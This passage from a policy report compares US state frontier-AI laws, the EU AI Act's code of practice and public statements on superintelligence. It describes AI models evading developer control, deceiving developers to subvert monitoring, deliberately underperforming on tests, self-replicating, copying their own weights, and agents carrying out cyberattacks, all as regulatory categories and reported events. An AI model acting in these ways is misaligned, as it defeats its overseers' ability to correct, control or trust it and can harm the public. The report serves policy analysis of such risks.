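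A different group of opponents objected to what the bill regulated. In a joint letter published by the trade association NetChoice (2024), they wrote that it "regulates model development instead of misuse". On this view, the state should pursue the person who builds a weapon, without requiring the company that trained the model to anticipate him. Lofgren and Eshoo preferred federal control of the physical materials needed to build such weapons. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) called Wiener's aim laudable but expected the bill to deter investment and weaken the country's lead.

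Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, caused a separate dispute. The AI Alliance's *A statement in opposition to California SB 1047* warned that infeasible requirements would reduce access to the most advanced models. Lofgren expected developers to stop releasing weights if they could be liable for how others used them. She also thought no entrepreneur would build on a model that its maker could switch off. The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li criticized the "kill switch" on similar grounds. In a reply to her, Bengio (2024) called the bill a "light touch" first step.

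The final text addresses only part of this concern. A developer had to be able to shut down the copies it controlled, but not those on other people's computers. It also had to take reasonable care that modified copies of its model did not cause critical harm, which is much harder to do after giving a copy away.

Many opponents also wanted Congress to act instead. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, and other Democrats pointed to work already under way in Washington. Lofgren and Eshoo acknowledged often defending California's right to pass stricter laws, such as on privacy, but thought AI was too much a national and international matter for a state law.

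People could also support the bill without fearing a catastrophe. In a passage quoted by *Astral Codex Ten*, the policy writer Dean Ball claimed that some of the actors who backed it dismissed that risk and simply disliked AI. Their union wanted to stop companies from copying performers' voices.

### Newsom's veto and the supporters' reply

Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. He also rejected the claims that there was no problem to solve and that California had no role in addressing national security risks.

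Newsom objected mainly to the threshold. The bill selected models by size and cost, which he thought could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data, while applying strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model. He wanted regulation to be based on an empirical study of where AI systems were heading.

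*Astral Codex Ten* replied that almost nobody had opposed the bill for leaving out small models. Opponents had asked for guarantees that it would leave small developers alone, and supporters had gladly given them. If Newsom meant that the state should regulate the uses of AI, *Astral Codex Ten* thought he had missed the point, because a terrorist group that fine-tunes an open model won't comply with California's rules. The company that trained the model is the last one in the chain that the state can regulate. In a post quoted in *California ai safety bill 1047 vetoed gavin newsom*, Wiener said the veto left AI companies with no binding restrictions from American policymakers.

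Newsom was right that the bill had a gap. Biden's order had set a much lower threshold for models trained on biological data, and SB 1047 had no separate threshold for them. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the bill's computation threshold, but the $100 million minimum would have stayed, so a biological model that cost less would still have escaped. This was a reason to add such models to the bill, but a weak reason to leave the largest ones without binding rules, especially for someone who thought the state should act before a catastrophe. The supporters also had the stronger argument about whether to regulate AI by its uses, at least for weapons, because a rule for hospitals or employers does nothing to stop a terrorist.

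### A split over duties

The signatories divided mainly over who should bear which duty, and to which government. In their letters, OpenAI, Anthropic and the professors did not deny that AI could contribute to a catastrophe. OpenAI's objection extended even to CBRN weapons, the least disputed threat, because it wanted federal agencies to handle them. Anthropic asked legislators to delete the vague fourth category of harm but not the clause on autonomous conduct. Google came closest to disputing the threat when Friend referred to "known risks", but the phrase is too vague to show which risks the company doubted.

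The signatories also split roughly by who would have to comply. The companies, unlike the professors, would have had to pay for audits and defend any lawsuits. Self-interest can't explain everything, though, because Musk supported the bill and Anthropic moved towards it. Anthropic also had practical experience to support its position, having found many ambiguities in its own framework when it first applied it to a product.

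How much regulation each signatory would accept may have depended on how likely they thought a catastrophe was, which the letters don't show. The kind of threat they feared also bears on the choice of policy. Liability suits disasters that leave a company to sue and a court to hear the case, so it offers little to someone who mainly fears losing control of AI permanently. Nobody in the 2023 coalitions publicly argued about these differences in the debate over SB 1047. The public dispute over whether the threat was real was between the bill's supporters and people outside the coalitions, such as Lofgren.

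## What changed in the US state laws that passed after SB 1047?

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked a group of experts to work out what California should do instead. Its three leaders included Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised the bill's "kill switch", and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former judge who later joined Anthropic.

The group's June 2025 report warned that AI could cause "irreversible harms" without safeguards and that AI's contribution to CBRN risks had grown, according to Semafor's *California governor Gavin Newsom seeks AI guardrails* (2025). But the experts recommended a milder approach than Wiener's. Under what they called "trust but verify", companies would disclose more about their models, and outsiders would check the disclosures. The experts backed no particular bill and avoided SB 1047's most divisive ideas, including the shutdown duty.

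Senator Scott Wiener tried to turn these recommendations into law with Senate Bill 53, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*. His office also presented the bill as a way to write into law what Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised voluntarily. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047.

### How SB 53 defines a catastrophe

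California's SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, counting any fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to a single incident in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or which causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The model also has to do one of three things:

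1. give expert-level help in creating or releasing a CBRN weapon;
2. carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
3. evade the control of its developer or user.

The third clause, on models that escape their developer's control, is new. SB 1047 covered an autonomous model only if it did something that would be a serious crime for a person. If a model escapes and accidentally causes a billion-dollar power failure, SB 53 covers that even if a person who did the same would have committed no crime. Escaping is not enough by itself, because the casualties or damage must still reach the law's threshold.

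SB 53 covers a narrower range of cyberattacks than the vetoed SB 1047, which included attacks where a model gave a person precise instructions. SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, so it excludes attacks that a hacker directs throughout. Wiener's compromise therefore moved the definition towards loss of control and away from one kind of misuse, which suggests that loss of control was not the main obstacle to a deal.

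The thresholds seem to have come from bargaining. In July 2025 the death threshold was 100, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, and legislators later cut it to 50.

### What developers must publish and report

A large developer has to publish and follow a frontier framework that explains how it sets capability thresholds, protects its model weights, and manages the risk that a model it uses internally will get around oversight. It also has to publish a summary of its risk assessments with each new model and send the state a summary of the risks from internal use, normally every three months. Misleading statements about catastrophic risk are illegal unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith.

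SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models. A company that wants to weaken its safety framework only has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic could therefore drop its pledge to pause, as it did in February 2026, without breaking the law.

Developers also have to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of these:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without authorisation, and a person is hurt or killed as a result;
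- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

The last kind requires no injury, but it excludes deception during a test designed to provoke it. Biden's executive order didn't require companies to test for deception, but SB 53 may require a company to tell the state if it catches its model deceiving it.

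The company has 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that the bar for reporting is high and advocates of stricter rules want to lower it. An agent that breaks into another company's computers without hurting anyone could easily fall outside all four categories.

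### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act started out further from California's model. The legislature's version covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul cut back the act's duties under pressure from the technology industry before signing it on 19 December 2025. Later amendments added California's size thresholds. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* concludes that the two states now use the same definition of catastrophic risk and require identical frameworks.

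Illinois followed in July 2026 with Senate Bill 315, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as closely tracking the other two. The bill's main addition is a yearly audit by an independent third party.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Scale of harm** | Mass casualties or, for some harms, $500 million | More than 50 dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 | Closely follows SB 53 |
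| **Model evading control** | Only through conduct that would be a crime | Separate clause | Same as SB 53 | Closely follows SB 53 |
| **Time to report an incident** | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 | 72 hours, or 24 |
| **Outside audit** | Yearly from 2026 | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| **Duty to be able to shut models down** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Largest fine** | 10% of the cost of training compute, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

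New York also copied the clause on deception, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The state set up an oversight office in its financial regulator. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The Illinois audit is less demanding than it may sound. The law firm Latham & Watkins calls it a compliance audit. Under a law built on the Californian template, that largely means checking whether a company has followed its own framework. An auditor could therefore find a company fully compliant even if its framework is weak.

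### California's auditor laws

California returned to verification on 9 September 2026, when Newsom signed two laws on outside AI auditors. Assembly Bill 1405 creates a public registry, and from 2029 auditors must register before they audit an AI system for compliance with state law. They may not review their own earlier work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was responsible at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Senate Bill 813 creates a higher, voluntary tier of state-approved auditors called independent verification organizations.

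Neither law requires an AI company to hire an auditor, but legal protection is an incentive to do so. If a company is sued over harm caused by its model, having had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. The article says the exact meaning is unclear, but courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

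The rules on auditor independence address a real problem. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies because they want to keep working with those companies.

### What happened to liability and shutdown

SB 53 and the two laws modelled on it dropped SB 1047's heavy penalties for disasters, its ban on releasing unreasonably risky models and its shutdown requirement. They require publication and incident reports instead, and Illinois added an audit. SB 53 originally went further. The law firm Steptoe writes that earlier proposals included a kill switch and third-party audits.

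California's SB 53 gave Anthropic much of what it had requested in its 2024 letter on SB 1047. The law allows 15 days to report incidents and omits SB 1047's catch-all category of harm and its identity checks on customers of computing clusters. Its own whistleblower protections are narrower, covering only employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents, although older laws still protect others. But Anthropic got nearly the opposite of what it wanted on penalties. It had asked for companies to be held liable mainly for actual catastrophes, whereas SB 53 penalises failures to publish, report or follow a framework, and sets no special penalty for a catastrophe.

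Companies can still be sued under older laws. OpenAI tried to limit this liability in Illinois by supporting a separate bill, SB 3444. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026) reports that the bill would protect developers from some lawsuits over catastrophes if they had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published safety reports. In November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

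### Who supported the new laws

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 three weeks before Newsom signed it, though it said it would have preferred a federal law. It also welcomed the RAISE Act after Hochul signed it, and supported the Illinois bill, according to the news aggregator Particle News.

OpenAI's record is less clear. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Chris Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 among the laws that OpenAI "has supported". But in a letter of August 2025, while legislators were still working on SB 53, OpenAI (2025) urged California to avoid duplicating European and federal requirements, some of which the company had already agreed to meet. *Gavin Newsom signs first-in-nation AI safety law* (2025), a news story, describes the signing as the end of a lobbying battle with big companies including OpenAI and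 Meta, so "supported" is a generous description of OpenAI's role. OpenAI did get a small part of what it wanted, since the state may accept an equivalent federal rule in place of its own reporting rule.

Fortune (2026) reported that by August 2026 OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53. It wanted companies to be required to promptly notify any organisation whose security a model breached during development or testing. In September OpenAI endorsed both auditor laws. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the bills then before Newsom, and said it had reconsidered because of a recent jump in capabilities.

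Google and Meta had less reason to fight SB 53 than SB 1047 because they had already promised to publish frameworks. This doesn't mean they endorsed it, and Meta's lobbying suggests that making a voluntary promise is quite different from accepting a legal requirement. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed the auditor laws because it thought California was setting its own standards while national and international ones were still being developed, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

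Safety groups supported SB 53, but not all of them thought it was enough. Its sponsors were Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, according to the California Legislature. The Center for AI Safety, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, did not sponsor SB 53. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state would have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to enforce the law. This criticism seems right, since SB 53 has no auditors, and the Illinois audit partly addresses it.

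### The fight over a federal moratorium

Congress nearly blocked SB 53 two months before it passed. Republicans proposed to stop states from regulating AI for ten years, and the House of Representatives approved the ban as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate version made the ban a condition for receiving certain federal broadband money. On 1 July 2025, senators voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

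Opposition to the ten-year ban was much broader than the 2023 coalitions. It included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, Republican governors, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, the Teamsters union, and catastrophic-risk groups such as Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation. Amodei wrote in the New York Times that a ten-year ban was too blunt and proposed a federal transparency standard. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, had negotiated a shorter ban but abandoned it because she thought it would leave children and performers unprotected. She then sponsored the amendment that removed the ban.

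These groups hardly needed a shared threat model to oppose the moratorium, because it endangered laws on deepfakes, chatbots, cloned voices and catastrophic risks all at once. Each group could defend the law it cared about without believing in the dangers that worried the others. Someone who dismissed the risk of extinction had as much reason to oppose the moratorium as Encode did. The groups agreed on little beyond letting states legislate. The argument had also been less one-sided than the 99 votes suggest, since many senators joined only once the moratorium was clearly going to fail.

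Passing a law requires more agreement on what it should cover than signing the pause letter did. But as with the letter, people with different fears could each find something to support in SB 53. Its supporters included the Service Employees International Union as well as groups that feared AI would go rogue, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. The law did not address job losses, but it established a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and gave labour organisations three of the group's 14 seats.

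Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later.

### Clearer threats or lighter duties?

Companies objected less to SB 53 and its successors than they had to SB 1047. There is some evidence that defining the threats more clearly helped. SB 53 specified a number of casualties, where SB 1047 used only the term "mass casualties", and it removed the catch-all category of harm. New York and Illinois then reused California's definition, so a company could prepare for much the same set of catastrophes in all three states.

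In 2024 the companies objected mainly to the duties, or to a state imposing them. By 2025 the duties and the largest fines had shrunk a great deal. Support grew even though SB 53 added a clause on evading control, the danger that experts disagreed about most. Lighter duties are therefore the better explanation for the growth in support.

Lighter duties are a weaker explanation for the companies' support in 2026. Illinois kept almost the same definition of the threat and added a compulsory audit, yet OpenAI and Anthropic supported its bill. If companies had only wanted lighter duties, they would probably have opposed it. Lehane's explanation, that OpenAI changed its mind as models became more capable, is plausible, but it is also convenient for a company facing criticism over its agents' behaviour. It may matter more that an audit checks promises a company has already made and can revise.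 OpenAI accepted the audit while also supporting limits on its liability in Illinois.

The laws' sponsors did not think they had solved the problem. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) asked the leading companies to agree on a framework for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capability grows. None of their laws could require coordinated pacing, which the five sponsors, including Wiener, called "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe.

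California may soon provide a better test of how far the agreement goes. On 18 November 2026, Newsom released a new panel's recommendations, which would restore much of what he had vetoed. Developers would have to undergo independent testing, show that they could shut down their models, and report incidents within 48 hours. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026).

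A California proposal would let officials order the immediate shutdown of a model if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of it. The developer could challenge the order in court, but it would apply in the meantime, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. SB 1047 gave officials no such emergency power.

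The legislature would have to pass all of this first. Cuéllar, who had helped write the cautious 2025 report, responded for Anthropic. He welcomed the panel's work on independent evaluation, and his published comments did not mention the shutdown power.

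## How did the European Union settle its list of risks?

The European Union's AI Act came into force in August 2024, more than a year before Newsom signed SB 53, and it requires more of developers. SB 53 mainly makes them publish and follow their own safety plans, whereas the Act makes them assess and reduce the dangers of their most advanced models. The legislators left much of the work of specifying those dangers to a code of practice, which a group of independent experts, including Yoshua Bengio, finished in July 2025.

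### What the Act requires

The Act has extra rules for general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) reprints the relevant articles, which give developers four duties:

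- test their models, including by attacking them to find weaknesses;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks to the EU;
- keep track of serious incidents and report them;
- protect the models and the hardware they run on against cyberattacks.

A systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning abilities that at least match those of the most advanced ones. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The first condition suggests dangers that only the newest models pose, but the second includes violations of fundamental rights, which much simpler software can also cause. Much of the later dispute was about how to reconcile the two conditions.

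The Act's recitals, which explain its purpose but impose no duties, give examples of risks. The European Commission's *Recital 110* begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, and illegal, false or discriminatory content. An online copy of the recitals titled *Recital (40)* (2024) includes a later passage on risks that "international approaches" had identified, starting with "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control", a phrase the delegates at Bletchley had used in 2023. Misuse and loss of control therefore appear together in European law, in the same recital as discrimination.

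### Who wrote the code

The Commission's AI Office, which oversees the rules for general-purpose models, appointed thirteen experts to draft the code. It required them to be independent, with no financial interests in the outcome. According to the European Commission, the experts consulted more than 1,400 participants and received over 1,600 written submissions.

Bengio shares responsibility for the list of risks, because the chairs and vice-chairs of all three working groups on systemic risk signed the final safety chapter. But it would be an exaggeration to call the list his, since he chaired the group on technical safeguards and a different group, under Matthias Samwald, handled risk assessment.

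### From six risks to four

The drafters published their first draft in November 2024 and their second in December. Latham & Watkins summarised the six risks in the first draft. The table compares them with the risks listed in the second draft and the final text.

| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CBRN weapons** | Listed | Listed | Listed |
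| **Cyberattacks** | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| **Manipulation** | Listed | Listed | Listed |
| **Loss of control** | Listed | Listed as "loss of human oversight" | Listed |
| **Automated AI research** | Listed separately | Part of loss of oversight | A possible cause of loss of control |
| **Large-scale discrimination** | Listed | Listed, if illegal | An example that companies must consider |

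In the second draft, the experts explained that they had looked for harms that could happen quickly, set off other harms, be hard to reverse, or be caused by a few people but affect very many. Each risk also had to be recognised in major international reports, the company that made the model had to be able to assess it, and somebody had to have shown that at least parts of it could be assessed.

Loss of control fits the irreversibility criterion well but the practical criteria less well, because a model's intentions are very hard to measure. Discrimination fits the practical criteria better because researchers know how to test for it, but a court can often reverse the harm, at least in part.

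The third draft, in March 2025, changed the list much more. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies commit to "selecting" the systemic risks that are significant enough to need further work. The draft also moves harms to fundamental rights into an appendix of risks for "potential consideration", so a company can leave them out.

### The rights groups' objection

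Some groups had wanted a longer list. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) had asked the drafters to add "violations of fundamental rights at scale" to the second draft. It also complained that the phrase "are encouraged" appeared 30 times.

After the third draft, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's charity 5Rights, the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 and others wrote to the Commission. In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), they objected that companies could now ignore fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. Outside assessors would check only the risks a company had picked. Companies that build products on a model might never learn about the other risks.

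The groups answered three arguments for the change:

1. *The code should be easy to follow, and many companies already use similar frameworks.* The groups replied that only one of the company frameworks the drafters had cited made a meaningful attempt to address human rights and child sexual abuse.
2. *Harm to people's rights comes mainly from how a product uses a model.* They replied that it also depends on how the developer trains the model, and that the Act makes developers responsible for systemic risks even when other companies have duties too.
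3. *A systemic risk has to come from the abilities of the most advanced models.* They replied that the Act also covers models with an equivalent impact, and that legislators who had negotiated the Act had just written to the Commission in support of the broader reading.

The groups were right about the first argument. If regulators take their list from company frameworks, the companies have in effect chosen which risks to regulate. The second argument is only partly true. An employer decides whether to use a model for hiring, but the developer can still test the model for bias. The British institute had done something very similar in its study of career advice.

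The third argument is harder to answer. The chairs defended it in a statement published with the final code, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces. They called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of the Act's definition. A more capable model is plausibly better at hacking or persuading people, but it isn't obviously more biased. The chairs' reading also explains why the duties fall on so few companies, which they assumed would number only 5 to 15. But if the legislators cared only about dangers new at the frontier, it is odd that they mentioned fundamental rights in the definition.

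The rights groups wanted the drafters to add to the list, not to remove loss of control from it. Some critics of the pause letter, by contrast, had dismissed such fears as a distraction. Two of the groups that signed, The Future Society and Pour Demain, also work on the dangers of advanced AI. The signatories supported their criticism of one of Bengio's documents by citing another, the International AI Safety Report, which he had chaired, as evidence that experts recognised bias and abusive images as established harms.

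They also feared that the chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code" so that more companies would sign. The letter gives no evidence for this suspicion about the chairs' motives, but the code was voluntary, so the chairs did need companies to join.

### What happened to discrimination

The final text gave the rights groups part of what they wanted. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every company to assess four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Each company must also list other possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and work out which of them are systemic. It must draw on examples that include discrimination, loss of privacy and child sexual abuse material.

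So a company can't leave discrimination out, which the third draft had allowed, but it can examine the risk and decide that it isn't systemic. One of the tests is whether the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a company could argue that discrimination fails it because older models are just as biased. The rights groups won a duty to investigate, but whether a company must do anything more still depends on the chairs' reading.

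Britain had also dropped bias and kept loss of control when it renamed its institute five months earlier, but the European drafters gave legal reasons for treating the two risks differently.

### What a company must do about loss of control

The code defines loss of control as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible causes include misalignment, deception, self-replication, power-seeking, resistance to goal changes, and AI systems that create or improve other AI systems. The second draft had linked the risk to public safety threats. The final definition doesn't mention deaths or damage, whereas California's law applies only when casualties or costs exceed a set threshold.

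A company that signs the safety chapter promises to take several steps:

1. It describes scenarios in which people could lose control of the model.
2. It tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests have to reduce the chance that the model deceives its testers, for example by deliberately doing badly.
3. It defines measurable levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and explains which levels are acceptable. It has to leave a margin for mistakes, such as tests that miss some of the model's abilities.
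4. It adds safeguards if the risk is too high. These could include filtering the training data, limiting who can use the model, or protecting other safeguards from a model that tries to get around them.
5. It continues only if the risk is acceptable. Otherwise it may have to restrict the model, withdraw it or keep it off the market.
6. It sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and explains what would make the justification fail.

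The third step is surprisingly demanding. For most risks, companies can use another standard if measurable levels aren't suitable, but not for the four compulsory ones. They must also define the levels by what a model can do. OpenAI's framework had no threshold for most abilities relevant to loss of control, and xAI's honesty score measures a tendency rather than an ability, so it probably wouldn't be enough by itself.

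The weakness is that each company sets its own levels and is the first to judge whether the risk is acceptable. Samwald and colleagues require companies to bring in independent evaluators in most cases, but a company can go ahead without them if it has looked for qualified ones and found none.

The fifth step applies to developing a model as well as selling it. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its own pledge to pause, but it had signed the code in 2025, so it was still committed not to continue developing or selling a model if the risks were unacceptable. How much that commitment restrains Anthropic depends on which risks it considers acceptable.

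Companies also have to report serious incidents. They have two days if a model contributes to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, ten if someone dies, and 15 for other serious harm to people, rights, property or the environment. They have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes a model copying its own weights out of secure storage. A break-in by an AI agent could therefore trigger a report in Europe even if it hurt nobody, though perhaps not in California.

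### Who signed

The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Only the last concerns systemic risks (European Commission, 2025). OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole code.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the code's safety chapter. It supported the parts that promote safety, but thought that the rest would harm innovation and that the copyright rules went too far. It still has to obey the Act's rules on copyright and transparency, but must find another way to show that it does.

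Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. He objected to how much it required of companies and didn't single out loss of control or any other risk on the list.

These choices, like the companies' first frameworks, roughly match who had signed the 2023 warnings. But Amazon and Mistral also signed the code, though their chief executives had not signed the extinction statement. A company could easily have signed the code because it wanted a simpler way to comply with a law that applied to it anyway.

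The list may have influenced companies whatever their reasons for signing. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its own framework three months before the final code came out, but its later document for regulators covers all four compulsory risks. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework two months after the code came out, although it may have already planned to.

### Enforcement since August 2026

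The Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. The AI Office promised that for the first year it would treat companies that had signed the code but not yet fully implemented it as acting in good faith. That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules with fines. Companies have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply, according to the European Commission.

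The Commission concentrates on whether companies that signed the code follow it. This makes enforcement more predictable, but following the code doesn't prove that a company has obeyed the Act. Meta refused to sign, so it avoided the code's procedures, but it has the same legal duties to address systemic risks and must show in some other way that it meets them.

Officials may find it harder to challenge what companies tell them. To reject a company's claim that its loss-of-control risk is acceptable, the AI Office needs people who understand the tests as well as the company does. The chairs wanted the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and recommended recruiting as the British institute had, with higher pay and trips to California. They also warned that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computation threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to raise the threshold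 or find a better one. Otherwise the office's few specialists could spend their time on models no longer near the frontier.

The AI Office has said it will review the code at least every two years, which will give the rights groups another chance to argue for putting discrimination back on the compulsory list.

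## How does the 2025 superintelligence statement differ from the 2023 extinction statement?

On 22 October 2025, three weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, the Future of Life Institute released a short public warning about superintelligence. The institute had organised the pause letter in 2023, but its new statement followed the format of the Center for AI Safety's extinction statement, with a single 30-word sentence under a brief preamble. The Center for AI Safety's 2023 preamble said it aimed to "create common knowledge of the growing number of experts and public figures" who took AI's most severe risks seriously. The institute used the same twelve words about people who oppose a rush to superintelligence.

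### A harm without a remedy, and a remedy without a harm

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would stay in place until scientists broadly agreed that the work would be done "safely and controllably" and there was "strong public buy-in".

| | Extinction statement, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 |
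|---|---|---|
| **Object** | Any risk of extinction from AI | AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks |
| **Harm named in the sentence** | Extinction | None |
| **Request** | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Prohibit development |
| **Conditions for ending it** | None | Scientific consensus and public buy-in |
| **Who should act** | Not specified | Not specified |
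| **Harms in the preamble** | "Important and urgent risks", without examples | Economic obsolescence, disempowerment, loss of freedom, civil liberties, dignity and control, national security risks, extinction |

The 2025 statement's narrower focus on superintelligence leaves out many of the dangers that governments and companies had spent two years working on. Suppose a cult used a model well short of superintelligence to design a pathogen that could kill everyone. The extinction statement covers that danger, but a ban on superintelligence would not have stopped anyone from building the model. The 2025 statement covers misuse only through the word "safely". Yoshua Bengio read the word that way in the launch announcement, which the institute's website now carries as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. He wanted systems that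 cannot harm people, "whether through misalignment or malicious use".

Dan Hendrycks left remedies out of the 2023 statement because he thought they would divide people who agreed about the danger. The 2025 organisers did roughly the reverse, specifying the remedy and letting signatories choose a harm from the preamble. The signatories chose very different ones. In comments Hardin collected, Stuart Russell wrote about extinction, while the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt complained about companies that "groom our kids" and make money from advertisements. Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader, called superintelligent machines immoral and unnecessary as well as dangerous, and Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, worried about human rights and dignity. The pause letter's signatories had been about as varied.

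The 2025 statement is more precise than the 2023 one about policy but less precise about the threat. Even on policy it is not very precise, because its preamble sets the threshold for superintelligence at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the launch announcement defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" of them. A system that beat everyone at 60% of tasks would meet the announcement's definition but fall far short of the preamble's. The difference hardly matters in a press release, but in a statute it would determine which models were illegal.

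The request is also quite different from the pause letter's. The six-month pause would have begun at once and applied to any system more powerful than GPT-4. The 2025 prohibition has no fixed end, but it applies to superintelligence, which nobody had built. Zvi Mowshowitz, who signed both one-sentence statements but refused to sign the pause letter, placed the 2025 statement between the extinction statement and the pause letter. He wrote in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the loudest objectors thought superintelligence was years away, so by their own reckoning a reasonable ban would barely affect AI development in the meantime.

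### Who signed again

| | Pause letter | Extinction statement | Superintelligence statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Bengio, Russell, Mostaque** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Hinton** | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Wozniak** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Musk** | Yes | No | No |
| **Altman, Amodei, Hassabis** | No | Yes | No |

Hinton's signature is the most surprising, because he objected to a pause in 2023 on the grounds that China would carry on. That objection applies equally to a ban that only some countries adopt. But the 2025 statement doesn't specify which countries would impose the ban or how, so he could sign it without claiming that anyone had solved this problem.

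The heads of the three leading AI companies did not sign the 2025 statement. An undated forum post, *AI company heads should sign the Superintelligence Statement (by their professed values)*, urges Musk, Hassabis and Amodei to sign, so they evidently hadn't by then. Altman evidently didn't sign either. The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* names Emad Mostaque and Peng Zhang as examples of company executives who signed, and the institute would hardly have left out the head of OpenAI.

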